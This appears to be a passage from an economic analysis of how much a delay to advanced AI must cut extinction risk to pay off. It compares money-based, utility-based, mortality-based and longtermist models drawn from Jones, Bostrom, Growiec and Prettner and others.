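Using both the 12 percent discount rate and the higher VSL lowers the break-even for 30 percent growth to 3.5 points, a little over a third of the original figure. That change is large, but much smaller than the 1,500-fold range between forecasts.

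### If the delayed economy catches up

The D × L rule assumes that the delayed economy stays exactly D years behind until AI's whole gain has arrived. The lag could shrink if chips and software kept improving during the delay, or if firms used the time to prepare. It could also grow. The rule is easy to adjust for either case:

cost of the delay = average lag × L

The lag is averaged over the height of the curve, so it matters most in years when AI's gain is growing fastest. Suppose a one-year lag shrinks steadily to zero over ten years. If AI adds 0.6 points a year, the average lag is six months and the break-even risk reduction halves to 0.03 points. With 30 percent growth, it falls by two thirds, from 9.7 to 3.1 points, because the largest gains come near the end, when the lag is almost gone. To catch up, the delayed economy would have to grow by about 34 percent a year for nine years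 instead of 30 percent for ten.

Whether that could happen depends on what the policy restricts. A technical note from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving models a similar lag between countries. The poorer country automates the same work as the richer one, but D years later, because its labour is cheaper or machines cost more to use there. The faster machines improve, the shorter the lag. This suggests that a ban on releasing AI would leave only a short lag if developers kept improving their systems, but that most of the lag would remain if the ban also stopped research.

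Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) assumes that the lag grows. In its model, an international agency enforces a two-year pause from the start of 2028, and regulation then holds AI progress to half its unrestricted speed. AI companies' revenue reaches $26 trillion in 2040, compared with $201 trillion without a pause. Without a pause, revenue passes $26 trillion around the mid-2030s, so by 2040 the lag has grown to about five and a half years. If the lag had stayed at two years, revenue in 2040 would have been $101 trillion.

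Bayesian Investor puts the present value of the lost revenue at $112 trillion, or 3.5 years of US GDP. Dividing this by the value of American lives gives a break-even risk reduction of 3.3 percentage points, which is probably too high. AI companies would earn much of the money outside the United States, so the calculation should count lives there too. Revenue also overstates income, since some of it pays for chips and electricity and some comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from another company.

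Most of the loss in this model comes from the regulation after the pause. Share prices in the S&P 500 fall by 27.5 percent after the announcement of a one-year pause, 27.8 percent for two years and 29.6 percent for four. The fall should grow much more with the length of the pause if the pause itself caused most of the damage. The $112 trillion cost of a two-year pause therefore also includes the cost of a decade of slower progress, which a government could allow or prevent separately.

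### Why the method fails under explosive growth

If 30 percent growth lasts for 20 years instead of ten, the break-even is 119 percentage points, but no risk can fall by more than 100. Each American would lose $11.9 million from a one-year delay, more than the $10 million value of a life used in the calculation. Taken literally, this means people should refuse to wait a year even if AI would certainly kill everyone now and be perfectly safe a year later.

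The loss from delay has no upper limit if growth stays faster than the discount rate. Suppose 30 percent growth never ends and the discount rate is 5 percent. After a one-year delay, output is about 22 percent lower in every later year. The economy grows by 30 percent a year while the weight on each dollar falls by only about 5 percent, so each year's loss has a present value 24 percent larger than the last. By the 22nd year, the total exceeds the value of all American lives. The total would be finite if growth were slower than the discount rate, because later losses would shrink. As long as growth stays faster, the total depends on how many years are counted.

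Bayesian Investor's estimate already has this problem, because it stops at 2040. Before discounting, the lost revenue adds up to about $543 trillion, and nearly a third of it comes in the final year.

A discount rate above 30 percent would make the sum finite, but then $100 ten years from now would be worth at most about $7.25 today, and most of people's lives would barely count. A fixed rate of 5 percent is also hard to defend, because interest rates would probably rise if people expected to become rich quickly. Bayesian Investor expects rates to reach 11 percent in 2029 without a pause and about 7 percent with one.

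Part of the problem is that the calculation holds the VSL at $10 million while incomes grow explosively. Jones notes that rapid growth would make people's remaining years more valuable, so he describes his baseline of $10 million as conservative. The Department of Transportation's 2013 *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* uses an income elasticity of 1.0, which means the VSL rises by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in income.

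As a rough correction, we can apply that rule to a person's income over the next 40 years. With ten years of 30 percent growth, that income is worth about 9.5 times as much as it would be without AI, after discounting at 2 percent. The VSL would then be about $95 million, and the break-even would fall from 9.7 points to 1.0. The next table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer periods of fast growth, again for a one-year delay.

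| Years of 30% growth | Output compared with the old path | Break-even with a VSL of $10 million | Break-even if the VSL rises with income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 0.26 points | 0.20 points |
| 5 | 3.4 times | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 11 times | 9.7 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 128 times | 119 points | 1.6 points |

The impossible results disappear, because even if 30 percent growth lasted for all 40 years, the break-even would be only about 8 points. The gap between Acemoglu's forecast and ten years of 30 percent growth also narrows, from more than 1,500-fold to about 160-fold. But the Department wrote its rule for ordinary increases in income, and nobody has measured what people would pay for safety if they were a hundred times richer.

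Even after the correction, the calculation also counts every dollar equally, no matter how rich the person who receives it. After 20 years of 30 percent growth, GDP per head would be about $18 million a year, or $14 million with a one-year delay. The calculation gives the missing $4 million the same weight as more than 40 years of an average American's income today, although the person who loses it would still be about 150 times richer than Americans are now.

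## The break-even when extra income is worth less and less

Economists give less weight to losses that fall on very rich people by converting consumption (what people spend on themselves) into utility, a measure of how well off they are. They then compare the utility lost to a delay with the utility a catastrophe would destroy.

### Risk aversion and the ceiling on utility

Risk aversion, written γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. Each time a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. Jones's 2023 paper uses the standard formula:

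u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with the US average today set at 1. Death counts as zero, so the constant ū is needed to make life better than death. Jones chooses ū to match what Americans pay for safety, which makes a year of life worth about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. This ratio is v, and v = 6 gives ū = 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

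| Consumption compared with today | Utility per year, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 times | 10.6 | 6.99 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no limit. With γ above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling of ū. At γ = 2, a year of infinite wealth is worth only a sixth more than a year of ordinary American life.

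### The highest annual risk worth taking

In Jones's simpler model, people choose how many years, T, to run an AI that raises consumption by g a year and has a probability δ of killing everyone each year. Expected welfare is proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving and the second is the utility of the survivors. Running the AI slightly longer adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also puts the whole of u(c) at risk with probability δ. Continuing is therefore worthwhile as long as δ × u(c) is less than g × c × u′(c). Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) gives the rule:

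run the AI while δ < g / v, where v = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

At today's American incomes, v is 6. An AI that adds 0.07 percentage points to growth is worth running only if its annual risk is below 0.012 percent, or about 1 in 8,600. That limit rises to 1.7 percent for growth of 10 percent and to 5 percent for growth of 30 percent.

These limits fall as people get richer, because v rises and they have more to lose. Jones considers an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, which people should switch off once v reaches 10. With log utility (γ = 1), v rises by only 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so they run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer. At γ = 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should never switch it on, whatever γ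 is.

Log utility gives stranger results at 30 percent growth. With the same 1 percent annual risk, people would run the AI until v reaches 30, which would take 80 years. They would accept a 55 percent chance of extinction over that time to become 26 billion times richer. At γ = 2, they would stop after about five years.

The simple model assumes no growth without AI, which makes AI look too attractive. Houlden added ordinary growth of 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. For an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, this cut the best running time from 37 years to 15 under nearly logarithmic utility.

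### The highest one-time risk worth taking

Jones's second model is closer to a decision about delay. All the danger comes when people switch on the AI, and if they survive, growth is permanently faster. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The model discounts future utility at an effective 2 percent a year, half for deaths and half for impatience, after allowing for births.

At γ = 2, total welfare is:

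U(g) = 7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + g)

One unit is worth a year of today's consumption. The first term is 350, which is what the future would be worth if everyone were always at the ceiling. The second is the shortfall from not being infinitely rich. Without AI the shortfall is 1 / 0.04 = 25, so the future is worth 325. With 10 percent growth, the shortfall is 8.3 and the future is worth 341.7. The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

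1 − 325 / 341.7 = 4.9%

The table's rows for 10 percent growth and infinite consumption are Jones's results for an AI that does not lengthen lives. The other two rows are this report's calculations with the same formula.

| Effect of AI | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points of extra growth a year | 0.5% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
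| 30% growth | 63% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

Jones used γ = 1.01 to stand in for log utility. If γ were exactly 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers a γ above 1.

In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity", meaning infinite growth. That exaggerates slightly, since at γ = 2, 10 percent growth removes 16.7 of the 25 units of shortfall, or two thirds of what infinite growth would remove. But raising growth from 10 to 30 percent removes only another fifth of the 25.

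### The break-even for a one-year delay

These thresholds are for never building the AI, but a one-year delay gives up much less. The break-evens in this part are this report's own calculations, which extend Jones's second model to a delay.

Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth and γ is 2.

1. Building the AI safely now raises the value of the future from 325 to 341.7, a gain of 16.7.
2. If the gain starts a year later, discounting makes it worth 2 percent less. People will also be 2 percent richer by then, which at γ = 2 makes the gain worth another 2 percent less.
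3. Together these remove 3.9 percent of the gain, so the delay costs 0.039 × 16.7 = 0.65 units. This is about eight months of today's consumption, or $26,000 a person.
4. The launch, a year from now, puts a future worth 335 at risk, measured in today's units.
5. The break-even risk reduction is 0.65 / 335 = 0.0020, or 0.20 percentage points.

The next table repeats the calculation for other forecasts and values of γ. It assumes the starting risk is very small, so almost the only benefit of waiting is a safer launch.

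| Effect of AI | Break-even, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points of extra growth a year | 0.01 points | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 10% growth | 0.73 points | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 30% growth | 1.35 points | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Infinite consumption at once | – | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

When gains were measured in money, ten years of 30 percent growth gave a break-even of 9.7 points, and longer periods gave impossible results. Here the break-even at γ = 2 is only a quarter of a point, even though the growth lasts forever. Even losing a year of infinite wealth is valued at just under one year of today's consumption, because the ceiling of 7 is only one unit above today's 6.

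Log utility has no ceiling, but it also avoids the impossible results. Growth of 30 percent a year adds a fixed amount to log utility each year instead of multiplying it, so discounting can keep the total finite. The break-even for a one-year delay stays below about 2 points however fast growth becomes.

The disagreement between forecasts therefore matters much less. Measured in money, the highest break-even was more than 1,500 times the lowest. With log utility, the break-even for 30 percent growth is about 130 times the break-even for an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth, and at γ = 2 it is only about 50 times as high.

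The gap narrows partly because this calculation treats 0.07 points as a permanent rise in growth, while Acemoglu expects a one-time gain. The money table uses a single gain of 0.66 percent and ten years of 30 percent growth. With those forecasts, the break-evens at γ = 2 are 0.0017 and 0.24 points, a ratio of about 145, which is still a tenth of the ratio in money.

For 10 percent growth at γ = 2, a higher discount rate raises the break-even, whereas in the money calculation it lowered it. Reducing the effective rate from 2 percent to 1 percent halves the break-even to 0.10 points, because a catastrophe then destroys a more valuable future. A rate of 4 percent raises the break-even to 0.34 points.

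Bostrom finds a similar limit in a model of quality of life. If life after superintelligence were 1,000 or 10,000 times better than life today, the best launch date would shift only slightly more than it would for a modest improvement.

### The value of postponing a danger that never shrinks

At γ = 2, if AI will kill people, delaying it by a year gives them an extra year of life worth about 6 units. If AI turns out to be safe, they lose at most about 1 unit by waiting. A year's delay can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI any safer and AI would bring enormous wealth.

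The case of infinite consumption is the easiest to work out. With a starting risk of δ, waiting gains 6 units with probability δ and loses 1 unit with probability 1 − δ. The two balance when:

6δ = 1 − δ, so δ = 1/7, or about 14%

Above a starting risk of 14 percent, people should prefer to wait a year for infinite wealth even if the risk will be exactly the same next year. For smaller gains the threshold is lower, because waiting costs less. These are the results at γ = 2:

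| Effect of AI | Break-even, very small starting risk | Break-even, 5% starting risk | Starting risk above which a year's wait pays with no risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points of extra growth a year | 0.005 points | below zero | 0.3% |
| 10% growth | 0.20 points | 0.10 points | 10% |
| 30% growth | 0.25 points | 0.15 points | 13% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 0.29 points | 0.18 points | 14% |

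A break-even below zero means the delay would be worthwhile even if the danger grew slightly in the meantime. With log utility, the break-evens for fast growth are much higher, at 40 percent for 10 percent growth and 70 percent for 30 percent growth. Someone with log utility who expects explosive growth would therefore seldom choose to wait without some improvement in safety.

These thresholds differ from Jones's thresholds for never building the AI. With 10 percent growth, γ = 2 and a starting risk of 7 percent, never building it gives a future worth 325 units. Building it now gives 317.8, slightly more than the 317.6 from building it a year later at the same risk. The year's delay gives up 3.9 percent of AI's gain but protects less than 2 percent of the future's value. Someone who cites Jones's 4.9 percent threshold to defend a short pause still has to show that the pause would lower the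 risk, or that people would use it to decide against building the AI.

The value of the extra year also depends on when the danger comes. If an AI would kill everyone 50 years after its launch, a one-year delay would add a year at the end of that period. At a 2 percent discount rate, that year is worth less than half as much as an extra year now.

A pause may also leave other dangers in place. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of running existing models. A pause suspends only the first. Suppose existing systems have a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone each year, and a successful new system would end this danger. A year's wait then adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, and the break-even for 10 percent growth rises from 0.20 to about 0.30 points.

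Houlden's search for the best pause length at first found hardly any worthwhile pauses. He later discovered an error in the code, and the corrected version finds some that the original missed.

### Growiec and Prettner's much lower thresholds

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a question close to Jones's. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with an AI that takes over all important decisions and either kills everyone immediately or brings very fast growth. With 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 45 percent with log utility. It falls to 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the table and the summary both give 0.28.) At γ = 2 it is 0.00115 percent, or about 1 in 87,000.

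Jones's formula gives a limit of several percent at γ = 2, thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's. Most of the difference comes from the value each paper assumes for a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the consumption a person needs to survive, which they call 1, and measure today's consumption as a multiple of it. Their results fit a multiple of about 47,000, which is probably today's consumption in dollars a year. That would mean a person can survive on $1 a year.

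That choice makes a year of life enormously valuable. The next table shows the value implied by their thresholds, then the results of repeating their calculation with a year of life worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's paper. The last two columns are this report's calculations.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk (Growiec and Prettner) | Implied value of a year of life | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption |
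|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 years' consumption | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 years' consumption | 16% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 47,000 years' consumption | 8% |

For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, valuing a year of life at 430 years' consumption means valuing it at about $17 million. People's actual choices about safety imply about $250,000. If survival cost $1,000 a year instead of $1, and nothing else changed, the limit at γ = 1.5 would rise from 0.28 percent to about 9 percent. The very low thresholds are therefore weak evidence for a delay.

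Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only after some years of fast growth. At γ = 1.5, they would build it only if extinction came at least 196 years later. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. The 196-year figure again depends on the very high value of a year of life.

Their results for log utility are more reliable, because they imply that a year of life is worth 11 years' consumption, which is much closer to Jones's figure of 6. They find that people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Because consumption in the scenario grows by 30 percent a year, people who gave up that much would be only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. If a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption, people should still give up about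 80 percent. So even log utility, the case in the table most favourable to AI, can justify a large sacrifice if it removes a large risk completely.

### Evidence on risk aversion

Economists estimate γ from how people save, invest, insure themselves and respond to changes in wages. Growiec and Prettner cite studies that mostly put it above 1. The forum post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) gives a measured value of about 1.5 and adds an argument from finance. Investors who maximize log utility follow a rule called the Kelly criterion, which leads to very risky portfolios, especially if they have misjudged the odds. People who are unsure of the odds of extinction have the same reason to be more cautious than log utility implies.

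But safety choices, the most relevant evidence, suggest a lower γ. In Jones's formula, a 1 percent rise in income raises the value of a life by γ + 1/v percent. With v = 6, that is about 2.2 percent at γ = 2 and 1.7 percent at γ = 1.5. The US Department of Transportation assumes 1 percent, which would put γ at about 0.83. Utility would then have no ceiling, and people in Jones's second model would accept a risk of up to 80 percent for 10 percent growth and any risk short of certainty for 30 percent growth.

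That is hard to believe. Existing evidence can tell us little about whether utility has a ceiling, because the answer depends on utility at incomes far above today's, and a γ estimated from ordinary differences in income may not hold at those levels.

The formula also uses γ to determine both how people weigh a rich future against a less rich present and how much danger they accept for the sake of wealth. Growiec and Prettner warn that the first may be a poor guide to the second. The γ of 0.26 in Bostrom's paper measures how fast extra years of life lose value, so it can't replace a γ for consumption.

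Houlden reports that Philip Trammell has questioned whether the ceiling is fixed. Someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines, foods and electronics that nobody could have bought at any price 1,000 years ago. If new products raise the ceiling, Jones's method understates the value of fast growth, because it sets a fixed ceiling based on today's spending. AI might keep raising the ceiling if it invented new kinds of goods, whereas people would soon get close to the ceiling if AI only made existing goods cheaper.

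A γ between 1 and 2 therefore seems most reasonable. With γ in that range and a very small starting risk, the break-even for a one-year delay is between 0.25 and 1.35 percentage points for 30 percent growth. For an extra 0.07 points of growth, it is only 0.005 to 0.01 points.

### Why poorer people may accept more risk

All these figures describe an average American. As Jones points out in the SIEPR article, an extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Poorer countries may therefore have good reason to accept more risk from AI in return for growth.

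At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption instead of 6. For an AI that brings 10 percent growth, that person should accept an annual risk of up to 4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the average American and 0.8 percent for someone twice as rich. The break-even for a one-year delay also falls as people get richer, from 0.40 points for the poorer person to 0.20 for the average American and 0.10 for the richer one. A delay that just breaks even in the United States could therefore leave people in a poorer country worse off, even though the danger is the same for everyone.

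With γ = 2, the calculation doesn't work for much lower incomes, because utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less and don't consider their lives worthless. Log utility (γ = 1) gives more sensible results at low incomes. Under it, someone who consumes a fiftieth as much as the average American values a year of life at about two years' consumption, and should accept an annual risk of up to 4.8 percent for 10 percent growth.

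People with the same income can also differ in γ. Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person and take gambles most people would refuse. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies. If a decision-maker like this acts on log utility when γ is 2 for most people, they will set the break-even for delaying 30 percent growth by a year five times as high as most people would.

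The argument about poorer people also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages collapse while the economy booms. A poor worker who owned no shares and received no government payments would then face the full risk of extinction while getting poorer, and would have good reason to prefer a delay.

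## Adding longer lives and future generations

The break-evens so far count AI's benefits as income, but its largest benefit may be medical, and GDP measures that poorly. If a laboratory invented a cheap pill that cured cancer, GDP might fall, because hospitals would sell fewer expensive treatments. The years patients gained would add nothing to GDP per head. A forecast of modest growth could therefore be right and still leave out most of what people would lose by waiting for AI.

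### When AI also halves the death rate

Jones adds longer lives to his model of a one-time risk by assuming that a successful AI cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10 percent growth and a risk aversion (γ) of 2, the highest extinction risk worth accepting then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. At γ = 3, it rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

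Only one input changes. Deaths make up half of the model's effective discount rate of 2 percent, so halving them lowers the rate to 1.5 percent:

value of the future with AI = 7 / 0.015 − 1 / (0.015 + 0.10) = 458

highest acceptable risk = 1 − 325 / 458 = 29%

Jones explains the jump by saying that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra income does little for people already close to the ceiling on utility, but an extra year of life gives them a whole year of utility.

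He calculated the acceptable risks for 10 percent growth and for infinite consumption. The other figures in the table come from applying his formula to other forecasts and to a one-year delay. They all use γ = 2, and the break-evens assume a very small starting risk.

| Effect of AI on growth | Highest acceptable risk, lives no longer | Highest acceptable risk, death rate halved | One-year break-even, lives no longer | One-year break-even, death rate halved |
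|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points of extra growth a year | 0.13% | 26% | 0.005 points | 0.51 points |
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 29% | 0.20 points | 0.66 points |
| 30% growth | 6.3% | 30% | 0.25 points | 0.70 points |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 30% | 0.29 points | 0.72 points |

AI that halves the death rate with almost no extra growth justifies four times as much risk as AI that brings 30 percent growth without longer lives. Halving the death rate also makes the break-even for a year's delay at least about half a percentage point, because the delay leaves the death rate half a point higher for that year.

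### The deaths during a year of delay

A rougher calculation counts deaths and needs no utility function. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people. If AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, postponing it by a year would result in the deaths of about 0.75 percent of humanity. A catastrophe would kill everyone, so the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough.

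If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 0.75 percent risk of death is worth $75,000 per person. That is about 120 times the $620 in income that a year's delay costs each person under Acemoglu's forecast. Preventing only a tenth of these deaths would be worth $7,500 per person, which is still more than the income lost to a year's delay at the top of the OECD's 2024 range.

Slow clinical trials would not make these figures much smaller. If new medicines took ten years to reach patients, a year's delay would move their arrival from year 10 to year 11, and roughly as many people would die in the extra year. The figures depend more on how many patients ever get the medicines and how long they live afterwards.

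An AI that cured a few diseases would mostly save old people. If they gained ten years each, while the average victim of a catastrophe lost 40, counting years instead of deaths would lower the break-even for preventing a tenth of deaths from 0.075 to about 0.02 points. This correction disappears if AI can reverse ageing, since an 80-year-old would then have as many years to gain as a child.

Both calculations treat a 1 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 1 percent of people. Each person faces the same risk of death either way. Jones notes that many people still think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the risk worth accepting.

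### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom takes the medical argument furthest. He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to operating on a patient with a fatal heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease.

His 97 percent cut-off comes from a model that ignores income and counts only the years that people alive today can expect to live. The 40 years they have left without superintelligence are roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (just over 30). The 1,400 years assume that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Launching at a risk x gives a longer expected life than never launching if:

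(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%

If AI added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life after AI were also twice as good.

The 97 percent figure depends on giving years in the distant future full weight. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the same model gives a cut-off of 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years come too late to count for much. The cut-off falls less if each extra year of life is instead assumed to be worth a little less than the one before. It is about 93 percent without discounting, using the risk aversion of 0.26 over years of life that Bostrom takes from health economics.

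### How long to wait for a safer launch

To find the best time to launch, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. People should keep waiting until the risk has fallen to:

launch threshold = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before AI (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), ρ is the discount rate, and r is the speed of safety progress. When research removes 10 percent of the risk a year, r is 0.105, and without discounting the threshold is 18.6 percent. If the starting risk is 20 percent, reaching the threshold takes eight months. A starting risk of 5 percent is already below the threshold, so people should launch at once.

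The table gives his best waiting times. The first figure in each cell is without discounting, and the second uses a discount rate of 3 percent.

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none / none | none / none | none / never launch | none / never launch |
| 1% | none / none | none / none | none / 29 years | 14 / 76 years |
| 10% | none / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years |
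| 50% | 7 / 8 months | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 / 8 months | 1.3 / 1.3 years | 1.7 / 1.7 years | 1.9 / 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety research is very fast, a year or two is enough. If it is extremely slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk, and people keep dying in the meantime.

Discounting lengthens the waits because it reduces the value of the centuries of life AI might add. If AI also made life much better, discounting could shorten the waits, since impatient people would want the better life sooner.

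Launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. One version of the model assumes that life after AI is twice as good, the discount rate is 3 percent, and extra years of life have diminishing value. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 20.6 percent.

#### An inflated death rate

The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It applies the same 2.5 percent annual chance of death to everyone, which yields the right average of 40 remaining years but places too many deaths in the early years. Most people alive today are young, and most of their deaths are decades away. At 2.5 percent, about 200 million people would die in a year, more than three times the actual 62 million.

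With the actual rate of 0.75 percent, the launch threshold at 10 percent progress falls from 18.6 to 6 percent. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait without discounting rises from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less because the death rate would rise as today's population aged. The correction greatly strengthens the case for waiting at risks of 20 percent or more, but it hardly affects someone who thinks AI is already fairly safe, since launching at once is still best at a starting risk of 5 percent.

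#### Pausing late

Safety research may also speed up once researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom's model assumes that risk falls 70 percent a year for the first three or four months after general AI becomes available, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. If such a system were available today, the best pause would be 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5 percent and 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent. Both pauses end when progress slows from one stage to the next. At a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause would be 6.3 years.

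Under these assumptions, it can even be better to build the system sooner and use some of the time saved to pause before releasing it. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The conclusion depends on the assumed burst of progress, for which he gives reasons but no measurements.

He also lets developers run safety tests during the pause, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail them. Developers launch early if the system passes and keep working if it fails, rather than waiting for a fixed date. In one scenario, this lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. People are better off on average in both scenarios, provided that developers act on the results.

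### Objections to the surgery comparison

Bostrom accepts that waiting would do much less harm if deaths fell sharply before AGI arrived. In his example, people become confident that other medical advances will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. They might then sensibly put off AGI for 50 years. In the model with the late burst of safety progress, the best pause is normally 1.3 years when the starting risk is 50 percent. If the death rate has already fallen to the level expected from superintelligence, the best pause is 6.3 years, or 14.9 at a lower discount rate.

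Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could matter more than many of the inputs he varies. If specialised AI could find the most important medicines, a narrow-only policy would preserve much of the medical benefit while delaying general AI. He doubts that these medicines would arrive quickly, because clinical trials take years, but superintelligence might have to run trials too.

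**People alive today would gain different amounts from getting AI sooner.** An 80-year-old American has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year. If AI could restore that person to youth, a year's delay would need to lower the risk by about 5 percentage points to break even. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, the break-even is close to zero, because their death rate is already as low as the one Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring. He concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want AI sooner, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore involve less delay.

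Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that a person who has reached 70 has had a full life and so the young should come first. He accepts that this view would justify much longer delays, but argues that people may lose interest in living longer only when old age brings illness and loneliness. Many don't lose interest even then. In a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

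The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the people who build superintelligence would be risking everyone's life without consent. He thinks they should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people want what the model maximises. He expects that people would find the question absurd if someone asked them what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000.

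He has no survey to support this, but the model's assumption about what people want is also a guess. Estimates of how people value extra years come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for lifespans of 1,400 years. The point about consent is stronger, but it also applies to delay, because a government that postponed AI would be choosing for patients who might have lived to see a cure.

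**Bostrom's model leaves out future people.** Haggstrom considers this the most striking omission. Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only people alive today. He leaves the effect on later generations to future work and says that the results don't by themselves support any policy. He does consider that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he expects this to roughly cancel out, because young people also want their parents and grandparents to live. That offset applies only among relatives who are already alive, not to the unborn generations Haggstrom cares about.

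### What future generations add

Concern for future people might seem to favour speed. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated how many people could live around other stars. Our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the total would be 10²³, and every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives.

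He concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because the future is so long. Suppose it could last a billion years and each year is equally valuable. Then:

- A one-year delay loses a billionth of the future.
- A one-point cut in the risk of extinction saves a hundredth of it.
- The one-point cut is therefore worth a delay of 1,000,000,000 / 100 = 10 million years.

The break-even for a one-year delay is a billionth, or 0.0000001 percentage points. Even the fastest growth forecast makes no practical difference here, as long as the delay postpones the good future without changing its eventual size.

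The 10 million years would be far too high if humanity faced other dangers while it waited. Suppose wars, engineered diseases and other threats carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them. Each year of delay then loses a thousandth of the future on average, so it must reduce the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points to break even, and a one-point reduction justifies a delay of only about ten years. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the size of these other risks matters much more than the growth forecast.

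The argument also requires giving full weight to people who may never exist. The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes using this reasoning to judge AI by a different moral framework from the one people use for housing policy or medicine. With 10²³ possible people in the calculation, the interests of the 8 billion alive today hardly count, and many would see that as a reason to reject the argument.

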